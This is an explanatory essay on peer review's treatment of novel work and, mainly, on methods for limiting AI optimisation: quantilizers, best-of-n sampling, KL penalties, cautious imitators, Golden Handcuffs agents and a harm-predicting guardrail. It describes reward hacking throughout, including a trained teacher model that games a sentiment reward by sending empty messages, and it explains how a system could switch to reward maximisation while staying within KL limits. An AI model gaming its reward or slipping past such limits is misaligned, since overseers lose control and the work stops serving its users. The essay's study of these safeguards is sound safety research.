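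Reviewers who judge well on average can still reject exceptional work. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts sent to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004, according to Bloom's *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014). The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, and 757 of the rejected manuscripts were later published elsewhere (Physics Today, *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance*, 2014). Some of the rejected papers gained more citations than any of the accepted ones. According to EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), the researchers concluded that methods which raise average quality may also increase the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work. But citations don't show whether the journals rejected these papers for being unfamiliar.

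A larger study that did measure novelty found no penalty for it. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) examined 27,323 submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that researchers rarely cite together. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and journals accepted the most novel fifth of papers 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Reviewers were roughly neutral about novelty and didn't disagree more over novel papers, but editors favoured it. At the biology journal *Cell*, among papers that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth about 18 percentage points more often.

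Papers also did better if most of their references were conventional. The most conventional fifth had an acceptance rate 19.9 percentage points higher than the least conventional fifth, although *Cell* was an exception. Papers that scored highly on both measures, by making a few unusual connections within a familiar body of work, generally did best.

The main weakness is missing data. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated novelty mainly from published versions, so they had to leave out many rejected papers they could not trace, including about half of *Cell*'s rejections. If novel papers were especially likely to remain unpublished after a rejection, the study would underestimate any penalty for novelty. Novelty still predicted acceptance in a smaller set of *Cell* submissions for which the original manuscripts were available.

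Citations are a biased measure of whether the journals chose well. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that novel papers vary more in their citation counts and take longer to gain recognition, so an early count would make some correct acceptances look like mistakes.

The studies of grants and papers used different measures of novelty and different samples, which may explain part of their disagreement. Teplitskiy and colleagues also discuss an explanation from a model by Gross and Bergstrom. Reviewers initially think a surprising idea is unlikely, and a grant applicant has little evidence to change their minds. By the time the idea reaches a journal, the researchers have results. Reviewers could therefore reject a novel proposal and accept the resulting paper without being biased in either case. On this account, unfamiliar work needs some way to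 get its first test, because the evidence that would persuade reviewers doesn't exist before then.

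## What does quantilization gain and lose by staying close to human behaviour?

Quantilization limits how a system chooses an output, whereas a filter judges the output after the system has chosen it. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer picks at random from a group of outputs with high proxy scores, favouring those that people were likely to produce anyway.

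A q-quantilizer needs a base distribution, a proxy score and a number q between 0 and 1. It chooses in three steps:

1. Rank all possible outputs by proxy score, best first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the base probabilities, until the total reaches q. If the last output would take the total past q, count only the part of its probability that fits.
3. Pick one of these outputs at random, in proportion to the probabilities counted.

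With q = 0.1, the system picks from the best-scoring tenth of what people do. With q = 1, it imitates them. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that takes the highest-scoring output people could have produced.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible outputs and a flawed score:

| Output | Base probability | Proxy score | True quality |
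|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

A maximizer always picks C, the worst output, because the flaw in the score raises C's score the most. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 samples from the top-scoring half of the probability, which consists of all of C's 2% and 48 of A's 49 percentage points. It therefore picks C 4% of the time and A 96% of the time, for an average quality of 0.88. This is better than both maximization and imitation, which would average 0.74.

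Now suppose that C is really a discovery with a true quality of 100. The quantilizer still picks it only 4% of the time and averages about 4.9, while the maximizer gets 100 every time. The quantilizer's procedure is the same as before because it doesn't use the true quality.

### The guarantee

Write D(a) for the base probability of an output a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The probabilities counted in step 2 add up to q, so step 3 must multiply each of them by 1/q to make the total 1. Outputs below the cutoff get zero. For every output, therefore,

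Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as a harm that the proxy score leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all outputs gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of imitating people. MIRI's *New paper*, which summarises Taylor's results, gives the limit as 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. Nobody has to write the cost down, or even know what it is, as long as people rarely incur it when they act as usual.

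No other method offers a higher expected proxy score with the same protection. If a system made one output 200 times likelier than people do, and all the cost came from that output, the expected cost would also be 200 times higher. To guarantee that the expected cost is at most 100 times higher, whichever outputs turn out to be costly, a system must therefore keep every output within 100 times its base probability. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible by giving the best-scoring outputs as much probability as that limit allows and the others none.

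### The price of a rare good answer

Suppose the highest-scoring answer is right and has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, about the figure for AlphaGo's Move 37. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes it 100 times more likely, so it picks that answer 1% of the time. To pick it reliably, the quantilizer needs a q of about 0.0001, which allows the expected cost to be up to 10,000 times that of the base distribution.

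How much this matters depends on the average harm from human outputs. Suppose one in a million human outputs causes a disaster, and the right answer has the highest score in every case in the table. The table also includes a much rarer answer, with a base probability of one in a trillion.

| q | Chance of picking a 1-in-10,000 answer | Chance of picking a 1-in-a-trillion answer | Highest possible chance of disaster |
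|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| One in a trillion | 100% | 100% | No limit |

In the last row, the formula limits the chance of disaster to 1,000,000. Since no probability exceeds 1, this rules out nothing.

An answer can be that rare even when each of its steps is fairly ordinary. If a proof has twelve steps, and a mathematician would choose each one time in ten, its base probability is one in a trillion. If people will accept no more than a 1% chance of disaster, q can't go below 0.0001, and the quantilizer will produce the proof about once in 100 million attempts.

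Until the rare answer becomes certain, lowering q raises its probability and the limit on the probability of disaster by the same factor. A quantilizer therefore can't make discoveries more likely without weakening its safety guarantee. The actual risk may be far below the limit, since the quantilizer reaches it only if the disastrous outputs score high enough to be selected. But if people could trust the score to rank disasters near the bottom, they would have little need for a quantilizer.

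The method looks much better when good outputs are common. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents whose observed rewards are sometimes wrong, and found that quantilization may be more robust when high-reward situations greatly outnumber those with corrupted rewards. For example, an agent might be able to reach 1,000 situations, where at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more and ten have a corrupted reward. If it seeks the highest observed reward, it may always end up in a corrupted situation. If it picks at random among situations with an observed reward of at least 0.5, it ends up in a corrupted one at most 2% of the time. The paper explicitly excludes needle-in-a-haystack problems, where only one situation has a high true reward, and many discoveries are problems of that kind.

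### Many steps

A system that acts repeatedly can quantilize each choice separately. If each choice carries its own risk, the risks add up. With q = 0.01 and a base risk of one in a million per choice, the chance of a disaster over 1,000 choices is at most 10%, compared with about 0.1% for people.

The harm may instead come from a combination of choices that are each harmless. Suppose a system writes a file one binary digit at a time, and each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 can always write the higher-scoring digit, because this only doubles that digit's probability. After 40 digits, it is certain to have written a sequence that the base distribution would produce about once in a trillion files, and that sequence could be a harmful program. In general, if each choice can become up to 1/q times likelier, a combination of T choices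 can become up to (1/q)^T times likelier. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper also shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Quantilizing over whole plans keeps the overall limit at 1/q but gives up some performance. Suppose a system makes two choices, each worth a random amount spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that imitation earns 1 in total on average. Taking the top tenth at each choice earns 1.9 on average, with a limit of 100, while taking the top tenth of all pairs earns 1.7, with a limit of 10. The loss is larger for long plans that depart from human habits at many points, like the twelve-step proof, because such plans are so rare in the base distribution.

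### Best-of-n sampling

A language model can produce far too many outputs for anyone to rank them all. Best-of-n sampling, a practical method related to quantilization, draws n outputs from the base model, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each output when no two scores are equal. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^n, and all score lower with probability F⁻(y)^n. The system returns y in the first case but not the second, so the probability of returning y is

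F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

Best-of-n can return an answer y only if it draws y at least once, and the chance of that is at most n times y's probability under the base model. Its expected cost is therefore at most n times the base model's, so drawing 100 samples gives the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. With 10,000 draws, best-of-n finds a 1-in-10,000 answer 63% of the time, while a quantilizer with the same cost limit always picks it. Best-of-n needs about 30,000 draws to find it 95% of the time, which triples its cost limit.

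Researchers usually measure the distance from the base model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times likelier an output is under the new system than under the base model, averaged over the outputs the new system produces. Many papers stated that best-of-n has a KL divergence of exactly log(n) − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula gives an upper limit, which is sometimes far above the true value. If the base model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log(2), about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

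For n = 100, the formula gives a KL divergence of about 3.6. A limit on KL divergence alone would protect people much less than the sampling procedure does, because the divergence is an average. A system that produced a one-in-a-million disaster 30% of the time and otherwise followed the base model could have a KL divergence of only 3.5. Best-of-100 sampling would produce that disaster at most once in 10,000 outputs. This matters because many training methods penalise KL divergence but don't limit how much likelier any single output can become.

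Staying near the base model doesn't make the score reliable, either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared a proxy score with a "gold" score that stood in for the truth, and found that the gold score fell behind the proxy as optimisation continued, under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. At a given divergence from the base model, a KL penalty let reinforcement learning reach a higher proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold score.

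*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a newer formula that also includes the amount of human-preference-style data used to train the proxy. The study used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and trained proxies from models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results, both for best-of-n and for a method that gradually shifts the model's probabilities towards high scores.

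*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains why drawing more samples in best-of-n first helps and then hurts. A larger n makes the samples more likely to include a good answer, but also more likely to include a bad answer with an inflated score. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first as n grew and eventually fell, even though the scores of the chosen answers kept rising.

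Part of this loss is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues measure the score's error as a root-mean-square average, ε, over the base model's outputs. They prove that if the base model produces good answers with total probability p, any method that works by sampling and scoring can fall short of those answers by at least ε/(4√p). If p is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is a quarter of the scale. The shortfall can be this large because a score can be wrong by the full scale on outputs this rare while its average error stays at 0.01. This is a worst case, but proxies tend to be least accurate on rare answers.

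The same team designed a method that, like a quantilizer, caps how much likelier any output can become, but gives more weight to higher scores above its cutoff. Its accuracy on GSM8K did not fall as the number of draws grew. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) found that a softened version of best-of-n, which doesn't always return the top scorer, does better than ordinary best-of-n under some conditions when the proxy is misleading. Such limits protect against misleading scores, but they can't identify which of the rare high-scoring outputs are as good as their scores suggest.

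A reliable check can pick out correct answers that a model produces only rarely. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample kept growing as the number of samples increased by four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems with automatic tests, one model solved 15.9% with one sample and 56% with 250. Where no automatic check existed, choosing by majority vote or by a reward model stopped improving much after several hundred samples, because these methods could not reliably recognise the correct answers that were often among the samples.

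### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with few bits?

Some critics argue that quantilization adds nothing to the older idea of letting an optimizer send only a very short message. They say a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer whose strategy must fit into log2(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. That limit is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01, 13.3 bits for q = 0.0001 and about 40 bits for q = one in a trillion. Safety researchers had already considered limiting an AI's outputs this way and were not satisfied, so the critics consider quantilization a failure.

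The first half of the argument uses a long, fixed list of random samples from the base distribution. A sample from the top fraction q will probably appear within the first few multiples of 1/q entries. An optimizer can identify that sample by sending its position, which takes about log2(1/q) bits. The bit-limited optimizer therefore does at least as well as the quantilizer.

The other half of the critics' argument holds only if any strategy that fits into n bits has a base probability of around 2^−n or more. A quantilizer with q = 2^−n would then do at least as well as the best such strategy. This condition is met if the base distribution consists of programs written at random, one bit at a time, but human behaviour is nothing like that. A program that seizes control of a computer network might take few bits to specify, but its probability under a human base distribution could still be tiny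 because almost no employee would ever write it.

The first half holds for any base distribution and amounts to best-of-n sampling, where the optimizer chooses from a list of things people might do. The critics are therefore right that a quantilizer performs little selection, but wrong to treat 13 bits of selection among 10,000 human-like plans as equivalent to 13 bits of unrestricted instructions. The small number of bits also explains why a quantilizer with a moderate q can't find a proof that ordinary human behaviour would produce one time in a trillion, since finding it would take about 40 bits of selection.

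### When hidden effects can be good

The cost guarantee assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only make things worse. Carey (2019) drops this assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Carey splits an output's true value into the proxy score U and a hidden part I, and assumes that the hidden part lowers the value of human behaviour by at most k on average.

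If the hidden part can never be better than +c, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least

expected U − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

Setting c = 0 gives Taylor's case. Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. Suppose half of people's outputs have a hidden effect of +1,000 and the other half have −1,000. The average is zero, so people's behaviour looks harmless. But if the harmful half scores slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will discard the benefits that balanced the harms, choose only from the harmful half, and lose 1,000 every time.

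Carey proves that if hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either pure optimisation or pure imitation, never from something in between. If neither is limited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

Taylor's assumption seems most reasonable for short, contained tasks, where people can list the benefits they want and the main risk is that they forget some harms. It is harder to defend for a system that makes business or political decisions, because ordinary decisions there can have large good and bad effects, many of which nobody intended or noticed.

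### Whose behaviour?

Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted base distribution would come from. Someone has to show that it causes little harm, which takes more evidence the rarer the disaster is. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million human outputs cause a disaster, researchers would need to examine about 3 million outputs and find no disasters. Even then, a quantilizer with q = 0.0001 could have a 1% chance of causing one. In practice, the base distribution is usually a model trained on human behaviour, which adds its own errors.

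Demski and Garrabrant also describe q as a knob that seems to improve performance as people turn it down, while the risk of a possibly sudden failure grows. People who see good results at q = 0.01 will be tempted to try 0.001. Those results don't show that 0.001 is safe, because disasters too rare to appear at 0.01 can be ten times as likely at 0.001.

The two sources differ on what a quantilizer would do if it could build other AI systems. MIRI argues that it can avoid handing its work to a maximizer, provided that doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization in the systems it builds, or in itself when it makes improvements. Both points can hold, depending on whom the system imitates. Programmers routinely respond to a task by building an optimizer, which accountants hardly ever do.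 If one programmer in a thousand would respond to a given task that way, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could do so every time.

### What the experiments found

Carey tested quantilizers on three computer tasks, each with a proxy that can be exploited. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should stay upright and move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true goal is that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball.

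Carey collected 901 human demonstrations for Mountain Car and 3,835 for Hopper, and took 380 for Video Pinball from an existing dataset. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the best-scoring fraction q of the demonstrations, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey compared them with a system that imitated all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning agents trained on the proxy.

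The reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents by the true measure in every task. However, only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation, and the quantilizers for the other two tasks did somewhat worse. In theory, the quantilizers should have done best on Video Pinball, because it is the only task where the hidden part of the reward can't be positive.

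Small samples may explain some of this, since the top 1% amounts to only about 38 demonstrations for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball. The guarantee also holds only for a perfect quantilizer, and these systems approximated one. The experiments are decent evidence that imitating good human behaviour avoids some bad exploits. They provide little evidence about how much it limits discovery, because no task required a strategy that was missing from the demonstrations.

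Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable AI safe, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), says that quantilizers and similar designs restrict planning and execution across the board. It predicts a significant loss of performance and doesn't expect the benefits to justify it. These are forecasts, and the plan notes that most of the approaches it groups with quantilization haven't been tested in frontier systems. The arithmetic above supports the predicted loss for tasks that depend on rare answers, but the loss could be small for routine tasks with many good answers.

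LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. Quantilization may be more practical as one safeguard among several. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit their scores, recommends both limiting how far a system drifts from its starting point and improving the score, because weaker optimisation doesn't fix an unreliable score.

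### Widening the base distribution

Defenders of quantilization can reply that the base distribution could describe people working with tools, such as mathematicians with search programs or chemists with simulation software. If such tools raised the base probability of a particular proof from one in a trillion to one in a hundred, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could produce it every time, and its expected harm would be at most 100 times that of the base distribution.

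However, people with powerful tools can also do more damage, which raises the base risk used to calculate the quantilizer's limit. If the tools raise the base risk of disaster from one in a million to one in 10,000, the quantilizer's risk could be as high as 1%. That is still a very good trade, because the proof has become 10 billion times more likely and the disaster only 100 times. With other tools, the trade could be a bad one. People would have to measure the new risk, because the long record that made unaided human behaviour seem trustworthy doesn't cover people using the new tools.

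Using a strong AI system as the tool brings back the original problem. If the mathematicians mostly accept whatever the AI suggests, the base distribution consists largely of the AI's outputs, and its expected cost includes any harm the mathematicians fail to notice.

People could also widen the distribution by quantilizing in rounds, using each round's results as the base distribution for the next. With q = 0.01, three rounds can make an output up to a million times likelier, the same limit as a single round with q = 0.000001. The rounds help only if somebody removes bad outputs between them. A check that catches 99% of the disasters in each round and passes all the good answers cancels the hundredfold increase in the limit on disasters, so good answers can become likelier while that limit stays about the same.

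## What happens when the limits are learned from human behaviour?

Developers usually keep an AI system close to human behaviour by comparing it with an imitator, a model trained to predict what people would do. Any error in the imitator's predictions then becomes an error in the limit.

The usual way to keep a system close is KL regularization. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard goal for training a language model:

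average reward − β × KL(system ‖ reference).

KL is the same divergence that researchers use for best-of-n sampling. The reference is often the model before reinforcement learning. β sets the strength of the penalty, which the training program applies at each token (a word or part of a word).

Rare answers incur a large penalty under this rule. If the system always gives an answer that the reference gives with probability p, the divergence is log(1/p). That is 9.2 nats (units of natural logarithm) for a 1-in-10,000 answer and 27.6 nats for a one-in-a-trillion answer. With β = 0.1, the one-in-a-trillion answer is worth giving only if its reward exceeds the reference's average reward by more than 2.76. A KL penalty therefore discourages rare answers but still allows one if its reward is high enough.

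### What an imitator can't rule out

Suppose a pharmacist never overrides a certain alarm. An imitator trained on limited observations of the pharmacist may still give overriding a 1% chance, because the data don't rule it out. It is a good imitator by the usual measure, since KL(pharmacist ‖ imitator) is only 0.01 nats. A system that always overrides the alarm has an infinite divergence from the pharmacist but a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator, so a limit of 10 nats would allow it.

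More data would help here, since it would include thousands of examples of the pharmacist leaving the alarm alone. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) covers situations where more data doesn't help, because nothing like them has happened before.

Their idealised imitator treats every computer program as a possible description of how people choose actions, and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2^−n. It then shifts weight towards the programs that predict people best. This procedure is called Solomonoff induction. No computer can run it in full, but it is a standard model of very careful and open-minded learning.

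By the main theorem, once some event has happened for the first time, there is a strategy that earns almost the highest reward possible by the system's own estimate, and its total divergence from the imitator over the rest of the system's lifetime is less than Δ bits. Δ is the combined length of the shortest programs for computing the reward, recognising the event, and producing one number needed in the search for a strategy, plus a small constant.

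The proof takes any program that predicts people well and builds a "switching" version of it, which makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts that people will start maximising reward. The switching version is at most Δ bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. Because the two versions agree until the event, no earlier data can favour one over the other. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives reward maximisation a probability of at least 2^−Δ. If Δ is 20 bits, that minimum is about one in a million, and a system can switch to maximising reward with a one-time divergence from the imitator of 13.9 nats.

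The limit doesn't depend on how people behave, how much data the imitator has seen, or how long the system maximises. The system can also save its budget by imitating people until a suitable event occurs. A larger dataset leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this benefit grows extremely slowly. Every time step is a new event, and there are always later steps with short descriptions, such as "step one trillion".

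Other distance measures can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance measures how much probability a system moves from some outputs to others. A 1% limit on this distance would let the system put that 1% on whatever action scores highest, even if the imitator were perfect and no person would ever take that action. A finite KL limit at least rules out any action to which the imitator gives zero probability.

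The theorem implies danger only if the highest rewards come from doing something bad. Cohen and colleagues consider a system that could get maximal reward by taking control of its own reward signal. If the reward were exact, such as a proof checker's verdict, the same switch in behaviour would lead to correct proofs, again with little KL divergence. In this idealised setting, the KL limit does not stop the system from exploiting its reward signal or from discovering correct proofs.

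### The teacher who said nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and the system they were training played the teacher. Another model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores. The teacher had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

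With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many fit in the conversation. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few, and continuing the pattern then used very little. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all its budget attempting the same thing but could not make the empty turns reliable.

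GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the untrained Mixtral teacher better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time. A limit of 10 nats allows behaviour that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the teacher stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats away from human behaviour.

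Doubling the conversation's length while keeping the same total budget halved the average divergence per token. Silence did not become rarer, and with a budget of 20 nats it became more common. Developers who watch only the average divergence per token could therefore miss a lasting change in behaviour.

The experiment is small, with three trained teachers for each budget after the team discarded one that had learned poorly. It also doesn't confirm the whole theory, because although silence is a simple pattern, high-reward strategies may not be simple in general. It does suggest a problem for discovery with present-day models. A simple exploit can use little of the budget because the imitator readily continues it, while a long original proof may need an unusual choice at every step, each using more of the budget.

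Later experiments also found KL penalties unreliable against flawed rewards, although none tested the theorem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to satisfy an AI judge, with no KL penalty and with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Scores from a stronger judge showed that the model exploited the training judge similarly at every weight. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) got better results than a KL penalty by steering training towards regions where the reward is more accurate.

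The KL penalty does help in some settings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that systems trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty, while those trained on a reward model designed not to overrate unfamiliar answers did better without it.

Even a perfect imitator wouldn't fix every problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward's errors have heavy tails, some systems can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. Since KL divergence is an average, raising one output's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds only about 0.02 nats to it. If an error gives that output a score of a million, the average reward rises by about 1,000 while the system's usefulness hardly changes.

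### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping KL regularization but replacing the imitator with the one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The new imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the human to choose.

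For example, one model of a doctor might assign a 70% chance to drug A and 30% to drug B, while another assigns 60% to A, 30% to B and 10% to C. The imitator chooses A 60% of the time and B 30%, never chooses C by itself, and asks the doctor the other 10% of the time.

To decide which models are plausible, the imitator ranks them by their current weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the true model of the human starts with weight w, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human would. A KL limit based on this imitator is then at least as strict as one based on the human, and it excludes anything the human would never do.

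The imitator could need little human time. In a toy example, it learns to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. It starts with about half a million possible models of the employee it imitates. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which brought a request from a client. The imitator asked the employee about 487 times per run on average, and no client left in any run.

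The general guarantee is far weaker. It ensures only that the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite expected sum. The imitator could therefore ask with probability 1/√t at step t, which would produce about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stop producing more. The upper bound on the expected sum is also very loose. For the travel agency, it is about 10^50 if all the models start out equally likely.

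The number of missed answers is harder to reduce. If no person would produce a proof, the system can't produce it at any KL budget. The system may also lose proofs that people would occasionally produce, because one plausible model that assigns a proof zero probability is enough to exclude it. Asking a person for help doesn't recover the proof if that person doesn't know it.

The system can still outperform people by consistently doing what they do at their best. A budget of 10 nats is enough for it to always choose an output that a human would produce once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describe the aim as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and accept that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit a superhuman system's potential.

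Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. The guarantees require the true model of the human to be among the imitator's candidates, which is unrealistic for real people. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of plausible candidates, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues are reluctant to rely on them where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

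### Golden Handcuffs

The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) maximises reward without any penalty for differing from people. It has a reason to avoid unfamiliar situations because its model of the world allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number, even though real rewards run from 0 to 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose.

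If the agent gives probability f to receiving −L forever, its predicted value is at most

(1 − f) × 1 + f × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)f.

When the predicted value falls to −1 or lower, the agent hands the next step to a mentor, which may be a person or a trusted AI system. With L = 1,999, a one-in-1,000 chance of lasting disaster is enough to trigger this. The agent also lets mentors take over at random times so it can learn from them without exploring on its own.

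The performance guarantee compares the agent with its best mentor. For any fixed gap, however small, the agent's expected future reward falls short of the best mentor's by more than that gap on a number of steps that grows only a little faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. The share of such steps therefore shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is a minimum, and the agent may do better than every mentor.

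Mentors have to choose many of the agent's actions at first. In the proof, the agent starts a mentor session at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and the sessions slowly get longer. With these settings, if the agent looks about 100 steps ahead (a discount factor of 0.99), mentors choose about 70% of the actions around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth. A practical version might use other settings, but nobody has tested one.

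The safety guarantee relies on the same open-mindedness that weakened the KL limit. An ideal learner can't rule out that an event which has never happened will be followed by −L forever. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant, the agent's own optimising never causes the event before a mentor does. If L is larger still, mentors must cause the event many times before the agent's optimising will.

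The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones. An L large enough to prevent a catastrophe that a k-bit program can recognise also prevents every discovery that a program of k bits or fewer can recognise, until a mentor makes it. The method therefore most surely blocks answers that are easy to check. For example, a program that recognises "people have lost control of the system" would probably be much longer than the short program needed to check whether an output contains the factors of a particular large number. Setting L high enough to prevent the loss of control would then also stop the agent from being the first to output the factors.

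The agent can still exceed its mentors in ways that only longer programs can recognise. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it can't reach an outcome that requires performance beyond its mentors. They suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that they are safe. For instance, a mentor with a proof-search program could be the first to produce a new proof.

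Raising L also proportionally increases the upper bound on how often the agent calls a mentor for safety, and each extra bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the required L. The agent as defined cannot be computed. It might also build a successor without its limits, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

### Limiting predicted harm instead

All of these methods use unfamiliarity as a sign of danger. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), proposes estimating the danger directly. Their design, Scientist AI, centres on a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Developers would train it on a fixed dataset and never reward it for the effects of its answers, so that training does not encourage it to steer events. Most of its data would record only that somebody made a claim, not that the claim is true.

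Before the system releases an answer, a separate program called the guardrail gets two estimates from the predictor of the probability of H, a harm the designers have named. One is the probability if the system releases the answer, and the other is the probability if it withholds the answer. The guardrail converts each probability p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by α or more.

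Because the rule compares odds, it is strictest about harms that are otherwise rare. Raising the probability of harm from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. With α = 0.5, the guardrail would withhold an answer that caused the first increase and release one that caused the second.

The rule does not measure strangeness, so a strange answer passes if the predictor identifies it as harmless. Strangeness matters only when it leaves the predictor uncertain about harm. Suppose the probability of harm is 1% if the system withholds the design of a new compound. Releasing the design would leave that probability unchanged if the compound is not toxic, but raise it to 40% if it is. The predictor puts the chance of toxicity at 5%, so the overall probability of harm after release is 2.95%. The log-odds of harm rise by 1.10, and the guardrail withholds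 the design. If laboratory tests cut the chance of toxicity to 0.5%, the log-odds rise by only 0.18, and the guardrail releases the design.

| Output | Limit on strangeness | Limit on predicted harm |
|---|---|---|
| A new, correct proof | Blocks it | Releases it |
| A new, wrong proof | Blocks it | Releases it, unless relying on it could cause the named harm |
| A new compound that may be toxic | Blocks it | Withholds it until evidence lowers the predicted harm |
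| Familiar advice that causes the named harm | Releases it | Withholds it, if the predictor recognises the harm |

A limit on predicted harm therefore rejects far fewer harmless discoveries, but people would need a separate test to check whether an answer is correct.

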